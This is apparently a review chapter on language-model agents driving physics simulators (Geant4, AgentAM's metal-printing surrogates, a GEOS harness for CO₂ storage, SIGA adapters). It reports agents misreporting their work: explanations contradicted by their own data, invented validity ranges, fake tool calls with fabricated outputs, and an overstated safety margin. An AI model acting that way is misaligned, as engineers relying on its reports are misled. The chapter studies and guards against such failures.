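A second opinion is less useful if it considers only the argument. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked agents to tell two kinds of particle apart in Geant4, an established simulator of particles passing through matter. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent got a result that held up but explained it with physics that its own data contradicted, or claimed it for conditions where it failed. One agent correctly rejected a false statement planted in its instructions, then defended its method by citing a spread in arrival times of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds. The study has too few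 runs to show how often this happens.

Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions it has not used as evidence, then running the simulator under those conditions. This exposed four of the seven bad explanations, and recalculating a better measure from the same data exposed the other three, though Eulig designed both checks after seeing the cases. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) presents a MOOSE agent with a related check, which tests each finished run against physical laws that the result must obey. The graphene researcher's best test, like Eulig's, checked a prediction drawn from an explanation. If the copper was using up the methane, the loss should have stopped when the reaction was off, but it did not.

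## AgentAM: a validity range built into the tool

In the graphene study, the software did not stop the assistants from using a constant-density kernel on a gas whose density changed fourfold. A developer can build part of the validity range into the tool, where the agent cannot change it. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) applies this design to an agent for metal 3D printing and reports how the agent behaved in 725 test runs.

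### What AgentAM predicts

In laser powder bed fusion, a common way of printing metal, a machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts lines into it with a laser, and repeats this until the part is complete. The engineer sets the laser's power and speed. If the laser delivers too little energy, the pool of molten metal does not reach the layer below, a defect called lack of fusion. If it delivers too much, it drills a deep, narrow cavity called a keyhole, which can leave pores. At some settings in between, the pool becomes so long that it breaks up into beads, a defect called balling. The pool also throws out droplets, called spatter, which land on the powder and cause defects in later layers.

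AgentAM uses the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to call surrogates fitted to 279 simulations. Each simulation covers a single laser track in one type of stainless steel, computed with the commercial fluid solver FLOW-3D. The surrogates are polynomials that take power and speed and return the volume of spatter and the size of the melt pool. Fixed thresholds then turn the size into a label:

- keyhole, if the pool is more than 1.25 times as deep as it is wide;
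- lack of fusion, if it is shallower than the powder layer, which is 137 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick;
- balling, if it is between 2.35 and 3.7 times as long as it is wide;
- Good, in all other cases.

The simulations cover powers from 160 to 430 watts and speeds from 100 to 1500 millimetres per second. They include all but 11 of the 290 combinations on a grid of 10 powers and 29 speeds. Separate limits on the two inputs therefore describe the tested region much better than they did for the wing, where nobody had tested steep angles at high speed.

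### One request outside the range

One of the test prompts asks for the spatter at 500 watts and 800 millimetres per second.

1. The agent calls the prediction tool with 500 and 800.
2. The server clamps the power to 430 watts and leaves the speed alone.
3. It evaluates the polynomials at 430 and 800, and returns the result with the values it used and a flag for the change.
4. The agent writes the answer. Its instructions require it to tell the user about the change.

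The second and third steps are ordinary code and work the same way every time, while the fourth depends on the language model. If the request is for another alloy, the server returns an error instead of a number. This limit is specific to these surrogates. An earlier agent from the same university lab, described in *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Discovery* (2025), uses thermophysical calculations instead and can map lack of fusion for several alloys.

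Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani ran 145 prompts five times each. In the 325 runs that tested whether the agent understood the settings, it passed the intended power and speed to the tool 98.5% of the time. Every spatter value and label that they could check matched what the tool had returned. They also tested requests that the surrogates cannot fully answer.

| Request | Runs | What the agent did |
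|---|---|---|
| Power or speed outside the range | 50 | Disclosed the change in all 50, but stated an invented range in 8 |
| The same, after a change to the tool | 50 | Disclosed the change and stated the true range in all 50 |
| Another alloy | 25 | Declined to give numbers for it in all 25 |
| A parameter the surrogates lack, such as beam width | 50 | Recognised this in 43 (86%) |

Agents invented ranges because the tool returned the clamped value but not the range. An agent that saw the tool raise the power to 160 watts knew the lower limit but made up the upper one, giving a range such as "160–240 W". The problem disappeared once the tool returned both limits. Developers of other wrappers could easily make the same change.

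None of the 50 runs contained an undisclosed change, which is a good result, but the runs came from only ten prompts. Even if all 50 were independent, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

### Moving the input or refusing it

Clamping keeps the polynomials from extrapolating, but it can also give the user a result for a different setting from the one requested. At 600 millimetres per second and 330 watts, AgentAM predicts 69,297 cubic micrometres of spatter and labels the setting Good. At 392 watts, it predicts 145,658 and labels the setting keyhole. If the range had ended at 330 watts, a user who asked about 392 would have received a spatter prediction less than half as large, and the wrong label. Clamping moves the request for 500 watts by 70 watts, more than the 62 in this example, and the flag doesn't show how much the result might have changed.

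Clamping can also make a comparison misleading. Requests for 450 and 500 watts both become 430, so the two predictions are identical and power seems to make no difference. In one test run, the agent tried to illustrate a point about energy per millimetre with a setting of 0.20 joules per millimetre, but the server changed the setting and returned a result for 0.32. Another prompt required a power below 160 watts. In three of the five runs of that prompt, the agent offered a setting at exactly 160 without clearly saying that nothing in the range met the request.

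The server could instead return an error, as it already does for other alloys. This would leave the user without a number, but it would not answer a different question from the one they asked. There is also evidence that agents handle errors well. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,024 tasks in which a tool failed to supply a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the models never made up a value. When it reported "ok" but returned something stale, empty or corrupted, they did so in up to 45.3% of cases. These figures don't carry over directly to clamped predictions, which are real results with a warning attached, but they do favour a plain error whenever a tool has nothing valid to return.

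Refusal also has a drawback, because an engineer who asks about 500 watts may find the prediction for 430 useful. A server could return an error with the valid range and the nearest valid setting, and let the user decide whether to use that setting. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani did not test refusal for power and speed, so their results cannot show which approach works better.

Rejecting an input does not help much if the agent then picks another one. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) connects language models to fast models of climate and influenza and to a traffic simulator. Its software discards any call with a value outside the simulator's range and prompts the language model again until the call is valid. In 600 calls there were 30 retries, only four of them for invalid values. That is weak evidence about hard cases, because the test questions came from plausible inputs.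 If a question is outside the range, the loop can end only when the language model supplies a different value. In effect, the language model clamps the input, and no rule requires it to warn the user. A later prompt tells the language model to treat the simulator's output as "100% correct and accurate".

SimulRAG's other check deals with statements instead of numbers. A language model reads the simulator's handbook and judges whether the simulator can test each claim in a draft answer. It set aside 34.5% of claims about climate, 41% about influenza and 50.4% about traffic, and human reviewers agreed with most of these decisions. The model can consider conditions that have no numerical limit, but it can be wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes every question suits an available simulator.

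### With the tools removed

When the tool refuses a request, the agent has no number and may make one up. To test the model without tools, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani repeated the 725 runs with the same instructions and an empty tool list. The model never wrote that it lacked access to the tools. In 80% of runs it wrote a fake tool call as text. In 17.5% of all runs it also made up the tool's reply, including a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. In 63% it stopped after the fake call, so the user would have seen unusable text but no false number.

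The instructions probably encouraged this, because they told the model to use its tools for every quantitative answer. The researchers therefore tried two other sets of instructions. The first was neutral and only gave the model its role. The second also told it to say if no predictive model was available and not to invent results. The table covers the 505 runs that involved a request for predictions.

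| Response without tools | AgentAM's instructions | Neutral | Told to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tool call | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Other prediction or verdict, with no disclosure | 4% | 90% | 16% |
| Disclosure, then an estimate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Disclosure only | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| None of these | 4% | 10% | 5% |

In most of the runs behind the 90% figure, the model hedged its answer, and it presented the numbers as the output of a model or database in only 5% of all the neutral runs. The figure is therefore less worrying than it sounds, since a hedged estimate from general knowledge is a reasonable reply to a question about printing steel. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by asking questions that can't be answered without a missing tool, such as the current time in a particular village.

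How often a model invents tool use also depends on the program that runs it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 models and found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them. Commercial models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the program accepted the answer before it ran the tool. A developer could fix that in the program without changing the model.

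AgentAM's own protection is a filter in the chat program. If no tool has returned a usable result, the filter blocks any answer that contains the text of a tool call or gives a spatter volume or melt pool size in the surrogates' units. It blocked all 612 answers with fake tool calls and none of the 29 answers that legitimately used no tool. With only 29 such answers, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. The researchers tested the filter only on saved answers, not live.

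The filter worked much less well when the model wrote ordinary prose. Under the neutral instructions, it caught 14% of the answers that gave predictions without disclosure. Adding rules against stated outcomes and recommended settings raised this to 62%. When the model had been told to disclose, the expanded filter caught only 11% of the answers that didn't, because most of them gave a verdict in words. A rule against such verdicts would also have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers.

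Better reporting rules may help where a filter cannot. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested a structured policy for reporting evidence after a tool fails and found that agents made far fewer unsupported claims with it.

### Why the best setting lies at the edge

Clamping has no effect when a user asks for the best setting instead of specifying one. The search stays inside the range, so the server raises no flag, but the result is often at the boundary. Along the low-energy side of the Good region, predicted spatter falls as energy falls, until the melt pool is too shallow to fuse. The setting with the least predicted spatter is therefore next to the lack-of-fusion threshold, and often at the lowest power allowed.

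Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani compared 17 queries that had a solution both with and without safety margins. Without margins, the best point was within 10 µm of the lack-of-fusion threshold in 12 queries. In 10, its power or speed was within 5% of the range limit, usually at 160 watts.

These are poor places to operate. A slight drift in the laser can push the process into lack of fusion, and the polynomials have data on only one side of the point. The search also favours settings where the surrogate underestimates spatter. If 160 watts is the best power in the range, a lower power might be better still, but no simulation covers it.

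In one recorded session, the agent recommended 160 watts and wrote that the point sat "comfortably in the middle" of the requested energy range, with margin against drift. But the power was at the edge of the range, and the melt pool was only 9 µm deeper than the threshold.

The developers therefore added a second search tool with required margins. By default, the melt pool must be at least 15 µm deeper than the lack-of-fusion threshold, and the setting must not be too close to the keyhole and balling thresholds. Power and speed must also be at least 5% of their range's width from either limit, which is 13.5 watts for power and 70 millimetres per second for speed. The table shows the effect on a search for the lowest spatter with no other constraints.

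| | Without margins | With margins |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 160 W | 184 W |
| Speed | 349 mm/s | 411 mm/s |
| Predicted spatter | 39,677 µm³ | 55,470 µm³ |
| Depth beyond the lack-of-fusion threshold | 6.7 µm | 15.3 µm |
| Chance of staying Good if power and speed vary by 2% | 95% | 100% |
| The same, with a 5% error in the surrogate's melt pool | 80% | 96% |

The margins increased spatter by 39.8% here. Five of the 17 recommendations already met the margins and did not change, and the other 12 produced between 5.3% and 39.8% more spatter. The chances come from a thousand random variations of each setting, and the 2% and 5% are assumptions. When the researchers used the surrogate's actual errors on simulations that were not used to fit it, the median chance of staying Good rose from 72% without margins to 91% with them.

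Most of this benefit seems to come from the depth margin. With no range margin, requiring 10 µm of extra depth raised the chance in the last row from 77% to 96% and increased spatter by 17%. Adding the range margin increased spatter without improving that chance, because the random variations did not make the surrogate less reliable near the edge of its data. The range margin is the one most directly concerned with the validity range and may still be a sensible precaution, but this test could not assess it.

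When users asked for robust or safe settings, the agent chose the margin tool in 39 of 40 runs, and all 35 settings it recommended met the stated margins. A user who asks only for the lowest spatter may still get a setting at the edge, unless the developer makes margins the default.

### What two limits leave out

Limits on power and speed take a few lines of code, but they cover only part of what a nuclear engineer would call the area of applicability. The server can refuse a request for another alloy because the request has a field for the material. It has no field for the printer, beam width or powder layer thickness, so the agent has to detect when a user mentions one. Five of the agent's seven failures came from a prompt that named a printer, the EOS M290, and in one of them the agent labelled the results with that name. A printer field would let the server refuse these requests too.

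AgentAM's labels depend on the layer thickness in its model. At 300 watts and 1200 millimetres per second, AgentAM predicts a melt pool 92 µm deep and labels it lack of fusion because the model's layer is 137 µm thick. On a machine that spreads 40 µm layers, the same pool would pass through two layers, and the label would be wrong by AgentAM's own rule. The keyhole threshold is also uncertain because the researchers took it from work on a nickel alloy. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increases the Good region from 6% to 29% of the whole range.

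A new alloy or printer needs new simulations. In a test on the existing data, 40 to 50 well-spread runs were enough to reproduce the map of defects, though more inputs would require more runs. Choosing runs only to find the lowest spatter led to a good setting quickly but produced the least accurate map.

Some assumptions cannot be expressed as a field in a request. *Integrating Multi-Physics Simulations and Machine Learning to Define the Spatter Mechanism* (2024) explains that FLOW-3D cannot simulate realistic spatter. Ajenifujah, Ogoke and colleagues therefore ran a more detailed model in OpenFOAM at two settings, trained a classifier to tell spatter from melt pool, and used it to mark the parts of FLOW-3D's melt pools that resembled spatter. *Discovery of Spatter Constitutive Models in Additive Manufacturing Using Machine Learning* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2025) used the same method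 to produce the spatter volumes on which AgentAM's surrogates are based.

The classifier was trained on data from the two OpenFOAM runs, which were at 545 and 690 watts, both at 2000 millimetres per second. Both runs are outside AgentAM's range in power and speed. The server stops a request at 430 watts to avoid extrapolating the polynomials, but every spatter value it returns already depends on using the classifier outside its training conditions. Most versions of the classifier were at least 95% accurate, but this was measured on data held out from the same two runs. Checking the user's input could not reveal the mismatch in conditions, and a polynomial leaves no finished simulation to check afterwards.

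The defect labels have not been checked against printed parts either. They agreed with the simulation labels for 94.3% of the tracks, or 93.4% for tracks held out of the fit, but both sets of labels use the same thresholds. Ajenifujah and colleagues did a small experimental check of FLOW-3D itself, comparing it with real tracks made without powder at 1000 millimetres per second.

| | 150 W | 300 W | 450 W |
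|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth | 31 µm | 79 µm | 155 µm |
| FLOW-3D depth | 35 µm | 80 µm | 140 µm |
| Measured width | 105 µm | 161 µm | 181 µm |
| FLOW-3D width | 95 µm | 138 µm | 180 µm |

The agreement is fairly good, though the researchers had calibrated the solver to temperatures from the same experiments. Only the 300-watt track is inside AgentAM's range. At that power, AgentAM's surrogate predicts depths of 143 µm at 800 mm/s and 92 µm at 1200 mm/s, so its prediction at 1000 mm/s should be between the two. The measured depth at 1000 mm/s was 79 µm. The later simulations may have used a different beam or other settings, which would explain the gap. But the gap is at least 13 µm, nearly as large as the 15 µm margin meant to protect recommended settings from lack of fusion.

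## GEOS: fixed checks around an agent's simulation

AgentAM's server can enforce a range easily because it takes only two numbers and a material. A full solver takes thousands of settings, and the worst mistakes are often settings that are inconsistent with each other or don't describe what the user asked for. Taverniers and colleagues worked on this problem with GEOS, an open-source solver for underground flow and rock mechanics. Their test cases involve storing carbon dioxide (CO₂), which operators inject into porous rock beneath a layer that seals it in.

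The GEOS harness is a wrapper that runs the whole job, from the plain-language request to a verdict on the result. A language model does some steps and ordinary code does the rest. The harness accepts a simulation only if the run finishes and passes every required check.

### Which tasks go to the language model

The language model reads the request, extracts the numbers, chooses how to build the mesh and interprets error messages. It also writes the parts of the input file that nobody has written a rule for. Fixed code converts units, links the parts of the file, calculates the starting state of the rock and the pressures in the wells, runs GEOS and does all the checking.

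This split exists because requests and error messages come in too many forms for rules to cover, while the calculations have one right answer once the request is clear. Code gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can inspect it.

Underground water pressure, for example, increases with depth as p = p₀ + ρgh, where p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ the density of the water, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. At 2,000 metres, a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre gives 19.7 megapascals and a density of 1,100 gives 21.7. (These are round numbers, not taken from the tests.) If the language model calculates the starting pressure with the lower density but the fluid model named in the file uses the higher one, the simulated water starts 2 megapascals out of balance and flows before anyone injects anything. The fixed code prevents this by taking the density from the fluid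 model.

When a request leaves a choice open, the code applies a default, or stops to ask if it recognises the ambiguity and has no rule for it. The harness logs the defaults it applies but not the values the language model supplies. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) found a different gap in JutulGPT, their agent for another underground-flow simulator. JutulGPT logs its own assumptions but misses choices made by the simulator's defaults.

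### The five checks

GEOS has a schema, a formal list of the elements an input file may contain and the attributes each may have. Checking a file against the schema catches invented settings and missing required elements, but it misses wrong names that are correctly formatted. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* gives two examples. A typo in the name of a rock region silently drops that region from the solver's calculation, and a misspelt name for the injection zone produces a file that runs without injecting anything.

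*Physical admissibility.* Some of these tests check a single number, such as the density of the solid rock, which must be positive. Others check how numbers relate, such as whether the pressure in an injection well is higher than in the surrounding rock but lower than the estimated pressure at which the rock fractures. The harness does not silently replace an inadmissible value with an admissible one. A test can't run without the data it needs, and in one case the request included no fracture pressure, so nothing checked for fracturing. The tests also can't catch a physically possible value used in the wrong place, such as the storage rock's permeability assigned to the seal.

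One check tests whether the input file matches the user's request. If the user asked for 2 kilograms of CO₂ a second for 1,460 days, the file must contain that rate and that period. How much the check catches depends on how specific it is. The general check on permeability passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. For a request of 100 millidarcies (the usual unit), any value between about 8 and 1,200 would pass. This catches a unit error but misses two layers whose values have been swapped. The language model also extracts the requested values, so a number it misreads could appear on both sides of the comparison and pass the check.

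*Physics of the result.* After the run, code checks the saved results against physical laws and limits. For example, the increase in stored CO₂ must match the mass injected, and the fractions of gas and water in the pores must add up to one. One test checks whether the temperature is within the fluid-property model's validity range. Any warning or missing result prevents acceptance.

The physics checks missed a serious error during development. The request specified injecting 2 kilograms of CO₂ a second for 1,460 days, then monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The generated files set the injection rate to 10 or 5 kilograms a second and did not stop the injection. Injecting 10 kilograms a second until the last day would add 12.5 times the requested mass. The mass-balance test still passed because the CO₂ in the rock matched the amount injected in the simulation.

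The harness checks whether the outputs agree with the request. In the CO₂ injection case, the stored CO₂ must be within 1% of 252,288 tonnes when injection stops, and must then change by less than 1% of that amount during monitoring. After Taverniers and colleagues added rules for the schedule, five new runs passed with errors far below the limit. The harness can also compare results with a trusted earlier run, where one exists. In one test, the researchers made the first time step a thousand times longer and switched off a safeguard in the solver's iterations. The run finished and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%, against a limit of 1%. New problems usually have no earlier run to compare with, so a difference like this would go unnoticed.

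The researchers turned off the pre-run checks and planted seven errors, one at a time, to see what the solver and the physics checks would catch on their own. Four errors stopped GEOS at the start, and a fifth, a porosity of 1.8 (pores taking up 180% of the rock), failed the physics checks. The two that passed were a seal with the storage rock's permeability and a negative density for the solid rock. The physics check missed the negative density because it tests the fluid's density. The complete harness rejects a negative density before the run.

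Even perfect agreement checks would leave more than one possible simulation, because requests are incomplete. Lie and colleagues gave three agents descriptions of the same oil reservoir model: a detailed prompt, a technical report and a short journal-style summary. All three agents produced simulations that ran and looked physically plausible but differed from the original model wherever the text left a choice open.

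None of the five checks compares a result with measurements, so acceptance by the harness is not validation. Taverniers and colleagues compared GEOS with an exact solution for a column of wet soil under load and found errors of about 1% or less, but that is verification of a much simpler case. They have not established convergence for their two cases that combine flow with rock deformation. In one of these, an agent set up a site with three faults, and the run passed every check in under 11 minutes. But all 922 patches of fault surface stayed stuck, so the run did not test how well the model handles a fault that slips. The researchers leave experts to decide whether a simulated scenario covers the real problem.

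The code that reads the results can also be wrong. In a test, the physics checks detected all 15 planted violations with no false alarms, but the researchers entered the numbers by hand. When they instead used code to read CO₂ quantities from a rerun of an expert's input file, only one of seven closely matched the published GEOS results. The amount of CO₂ in the seal after 1,000 years was 3.2 times the published value. The researchers do not say whether the simulations or the measurement methods differed.

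### Eighty attempts

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input files for two simulation problems. In one, a plume of CO₂ already in the rock rises for a year. In the other, one well injects while another withdraws fluid. The model made ten attempts at each problem in each of four configurations. Each row of the table adds one kind of help to the row above.

| Configuration | Structurally valid files | Accepted simulations |
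|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, example files and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that calculates the physical set-up | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation fully solved the problem of structure but produced no usable simulation. In the third configuration, all ten plume attempts had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten attempts with wells violated the required relationship between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth exceeded a pressure limit. Both requests required pressures based on GEOS's fluid model, which a language model cannot evaluate while writing a text file.

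The structural corrections matter once the physics is right, even though they look useless in the table. Taverniers and colleagues took 20 saved files, applied the physical calculations, and ran each file with and without the corrections. All 20 passed with the corrections, but only 9 passed without them. Most of the files that failed lacked a pressure calculation that the well settings needed.

Twenty successes out of twenty are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. More importantly, the researchers tested the harness on the same two problems they had used to develop its rules. The result shows that the rules do what they were written to do, but it doesn't predict how the harness would do on a third problem. The language model was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it couldn't revise a file after a failed run. A stronger agent that could run its own calculations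 would probably score above zero.

### Repair within limits

The researchers became wary of repairs after a rewrite meant to remove warnings deleted the event that drove the solver. Their harness therefore starts from the existing file.

If a user supplies the file, the language model must specify a single attribute or element to change. It may delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it. Code applies the change to a copy, rechecks the structure and the physics, and discards the copy if anything required is missing. The harness does not allow the same edit twice for the same failure, and it hands the case to a person after a fixed number of attempts.

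The rules are looser for files that the language model wrote itself. The model may return a revised file, and code rejects it if it has lost a solver, a type of starting condition, a required section or all of its wells. This check does not cover individual events, so if a revision deleted the driving event again, a later check would have to catch it, such as the one on how much time the simulation covered.

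To test repair, Taverniers and colleagues introduced three defects into valid files: a broken reference to a well's controls, a missing table of how easily gas flows through wet rock, and a broken reference to the solver for rock deformation. Each defect stopped the run when repair was off. With repair on, the language model fixed each one with a single edit, and the harness accepted the result. For the third defect, the repaired run matched the original in all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement. Repair also left two valid files unchanged.

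These are good results for a narrow class of error. The researchers chose three defects that the harness could already repair, and all three caused obvious failures. The run with the longer time step finished normally, so nothing triggered a repair.

The researchers also tested a language model as a critic that reads the input file before the run. They gave it 12 valid files and 12 copies, each altered to contradict the request in one way that the fixed checks could not detect. The critic found all 12 contradictions, better than any rule did, but it approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. If 5 of every 100 files were faulty, a critic like this would flag all 5 and about 87 of the 95 valid ones, so a person would have to review nearly every file. The researchers had decided in advance to require at least 11 approvals of the valid files, so they left the critic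 out.

### Checks that always run and checks the agent may choose

The harness runs its checks whether or not the language model requests them. Many developers instead offer a check as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* compares the two approaches directly. Its adapter, SIGA, adds up to four parts to a general coding agent, here Claude Code running the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. One part checks the files whenever the agent tries to finish and, if the files fail, sends the agent back to work, up to a limit. Another offers the same check as a tool. The third is a one-page cheat sheet always included in the agent's instructions, and the fourth is a search tool for documentation and examples.

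The table shows how much each part changed the average score. The GEOS and OpenFOAM scores measure similarity to a reference file on a scale from 0 to 1, and the LAMMPS score is a language model's mark out of 10.

| Part | Agent's choice? | GEOS, 17 easier tasks | OpenFOAM, 30 tasks | LAMMPS, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before finishing | No | −0.008 | +0.168 | +0.91 |
| Same check as a tool | Yes | +0.011 | +0.007 | +0.83 |
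| Cheat sheet | No | +0.008 | −0.007 | +2.13 |
| Search tool | Yes | −0.037 | +0.005 | +1.55 |

In OpenFOAM, only the compulsory check mattered. All five configurations with it scored at least 0.835, and all four without it scored below 0.7. Missing files, the researchers' explanation, can't fully account for this, because even the bare agent produced every required file on all 30 tasks. The check also tested the contents of the files, and sending the agent back gave it more time to work. Runs with the check took about twice as long and cost about twice as much.

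On ten harder GEOS tasks, the adapter raised the average score from 0.720 to between 0.768 and 0.789, mostly by preventing a few empty or unreadable files that would have scored zero. Here the optional check did nearly as well as the compulsory one because the agents used it about three times per task. Neither version helped much with wrong values. On the easier tasks, a wrong value was the main fault in 12 of 51 runs by the bare agent and in 15 of 51 with both checks.

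For LAMMPS, the agents already wrote complete scripts, and their errors were in the values, so information helped more than checking. The cheat sheet's +2.13 is an overestimate because every configuration except the bare agent included the cheat sheet, so the figure also includes the effects of the other parts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced DeepSeek, no part changed the score by much more than half a point.

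Agents rarely or never used some optional tools. An earlier version of SIGA offered material like that in the cheat sheet through a working memory tool, but the agents never called it in the test runs. The same material helped once the researchers put it in the instructions. In another experiment, the researchers removed values from the requests and gave the agents a tool for asking a supervisor, played by a second language model. The agents used it in 2 of 64 runs. They mostly copied the missing values from example files for similar problems, and their scores were about the same as without the supervisor. Copying is sensible for a solver tolerance but risky for the permeability of a particular site, and a check against the request cannot catch a copied value if the request never gave one.

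Optional tools worked better for Han and colleagues. In 20 of their 21 sessions on the sand calibration, the agent chose to look up the documentation. In the remaining session, five of the twelve submissions failed because of wrong commands, and it was the only session to miss its targets. In a separate session with PFC, the program rejected five of an agent's trial commands. The agent had run four of them without looking them up, and it corrected all five using the program's output.

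The difference may lie in what prompts the agent. A rejected command gives it a reason to open the manual, but a plausible value or a finished run does not. According to Park and colleagues, only an inspection of the input script can catch silent errors. An agent therefore has least reason to choose the checks that matter most for these errors, so those checks should always run. Tools that help with commands can be optional, because the solver's errors will prompt the agent to use them.

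Telling an agent to check its work carefully is a weak substitute for a fixed check. *DyCraft* (2026), which presents an agent for 3D animation, reports that agents told to keep a scene physically plausible usually looked at a few frames and missed problems elsewhere. Its developers added code that tests the geometry for floating or overlapping objects and prevents the agent from finishing normally until the scene passes. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a compromise for engineering simulations, in which each step must pass a check before the work moves on, but the agent does the checking, partly by looking at images of the model. The agent cannot skip the check, but its judgment has the weaknesses that agents showed when they judged their own results in MOOSE.

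### Rules for each simulator

The main objection to a harness like this is that somebody has to write its rules for every simulator, and the rules cover only foreseen errors. The schedule check exists because files with the wrong schedule turned up during development. GEOS also cannot combine a fault created during the run with a certain type of well. The harness now detects such a request and sends it to a person, which is possible because the researchers had already found the conflict.

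Taverniers and colleagues largely accept this. They write that new physics needs new rules and tests, and that their results do not show that the harness adapts to unfamiliar problems by itself. But they argue that the division of labour can transfer even if the rules do not. The same library of physics checks served all their GEOS cases, from simple flow to faults. *AutoMOOSE* partly supports this, since it selects its tests according to the equations being solved, and laws such as conservation of mass hold in any simulator. Checks against the request are harder to reuse because they depend on what the user asked for.

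They also tried rule-based preparation of input files in OpenFOAM, without the rest of the harness. In a simulation of a dam break, with written guidance but no example files, the rules raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% in one version and to 60% in another. Example files that matched the case raised it to 100% alone. A heat-transfer case with five regions needed 56 consistent files, and the language model never produced a working set, even with a complete example. With the rules, all five attempts ran, but the code filled in most of the structure from templates, which is close to writing the case by hand.

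Writing the rules may be getting easier. The researchers used Claude Code and Codex to help write their fixed code, and an expert reviewed it. The expert still has to know which errors to look for, and nobody has measured how many errors the current rules miss. The researchers propose to start measuring this by freezing the rules, then running the harness on problems and defects that its developers have not seen.

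## Training a model to choose when to call a simulator

The checks in the GEOS harness start only after the decision to run GEOS. When an agent could also answer from memory, the language model makes that decision, and developers can influence it through training. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced one way to do this in *Adapting While Learning*, first posted in 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to answer easy scientific questions itself and call a tool for hard ones. Before training, it called the tool for nearly every question, which wastes computing time.

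### Learning the answers, then learning when to call

Some questions were about moving bodies, heat and diffusion, climate, or epidemics, and others came from two public sets of mathematics and science problems. A typical climate question is what the temperature in a given town will be in 2035 if methane emissions rise by 25%. Solvers supplied the answers on moving bodies and diffusion, and surrogates those on climate and epidemics.

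In the first part of the training, the researchers make the model call the right tool and write a solution using the result. They then train it to write the same solution without the tool.

The other part teaches the model when to call the simulator. The model answers each question several times without tools. If enough answers are correct, the question counts as easy and the training target is still the written solution. Otherwise it counts as hard, and the target becomes the tool calls that lead to the answer. This sorting repeats at the start of every pass through the data, because a question can become easy as the model learns.

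Training minimises a loss, which is lower when the model gives the target text a higher probability:

J = J_direct(all questions, tools forbidden) + J_direct(easy questions, tools optional) + J_trace(hard questions, tools optional).

J_direct is the average of −log(probability of the written solution), and J_trace is the same average for the tool calls. The first term trains the model to answer questions, and the other two train it to choose whether to call a tool. Lyu and colleagues had tried alternating between the two kinds of training, but the model got worse at easy questions. They think knowledge learned under instructions forbidding tools did not fully carry over when instructions allowed them, so the combined loss trains both at once.

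### What the scores measure

Tool-choice accuracy is the average of the share of easy questions that the model answers directly and the share of hard questions that it sends to the tool. A model that always calls the tool gets 0% on the easy questions and 100% on the hard ones, so it scores 50%. Training raised the score from 51% to 64%, but the model still made many wrong choices.

The headline gain of 29 percentage points is for answers without tools, which rose from 30.2% to 59.3% correct. With tools optional, the gain was 10 points, from 56.2% to 66.1%. The trained model without tools scored slightly higher than the untrained model did when it had to use the tool (57.6%).

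Training also saved computing time. On open-ended climate tasks, such as planning a shipping route that adds little warming, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 7.21 to 2.70. On epidemic policy tasks, it fell from 2.80 to 0.42. The share of acceptable proposals rose on both sets of tasks.

In the four simulator-based datasets, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the tool. When the researchers added random errors to the training answers, the model treated the affected questions as hard and called the tool more often. But a simulator used outside its validity range can make consistent errors, which a model could learn as easily as correct answers. The model would then treat those questions as easy and repeat the errors from memory without calling the simulator, so a wrapper that rejects bad calls would not catch them.

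### Difficulty and validity are different judgements

Lyu and colleagues generated their simulator questions by filling in templates with values from scientifically valid ranges. The model therefore saw no questions that its simulator could not answer, so it had no chance to learn to decline them. The description of one climate tool limits the year to 2015–2100 and restricts the latitude and longitude, but it allows any number for the change in carbon dioxide, so a request to multiply emissions by 20 would fit the declared format.

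A question is hard if the model often gets it wrong, so its difficulty changes as the model improves. The tool's validity range depends on its equations and tests, so training the model does not change whether a question falls within that range. The instrument pod shows how a question's difficulty and its place in the validity range can differ. Suppose the only tool is a fixed-density solver validated for both pressure and drag on such shapes at low speed.

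| Request | Hard for the model? | Within the solver's range? | Right action | Action learned from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the nose, 50 m/s | No | Yes | Answer directly, or call the solver if the user needs a traceable result | Answer directly |
| Drag on the whole pod, 50 m/s | Yes | Yes | Call the solver | Call the solver |
| Pressure at the nose, 272 m/s | No | No | Answer with the isentropic formula and say that the solver does not apply | Answer directly |
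| Drag on the whole pod, 272 m/s | Yes | No | Decline, and say that the job needs a validated compressible solver | Call the solver |

Training a model to call the tool based on a question's difficulty gives an acceptable action in three of the four cases. It fails when the question is both hard and outside the tool's valid range, which is also when the model is least able to notice a wrong result. Lyu and colleagues' measure would not detect this failure, because a model with a perfect score would send every hard question to the tool, including those the tool cannot answer.

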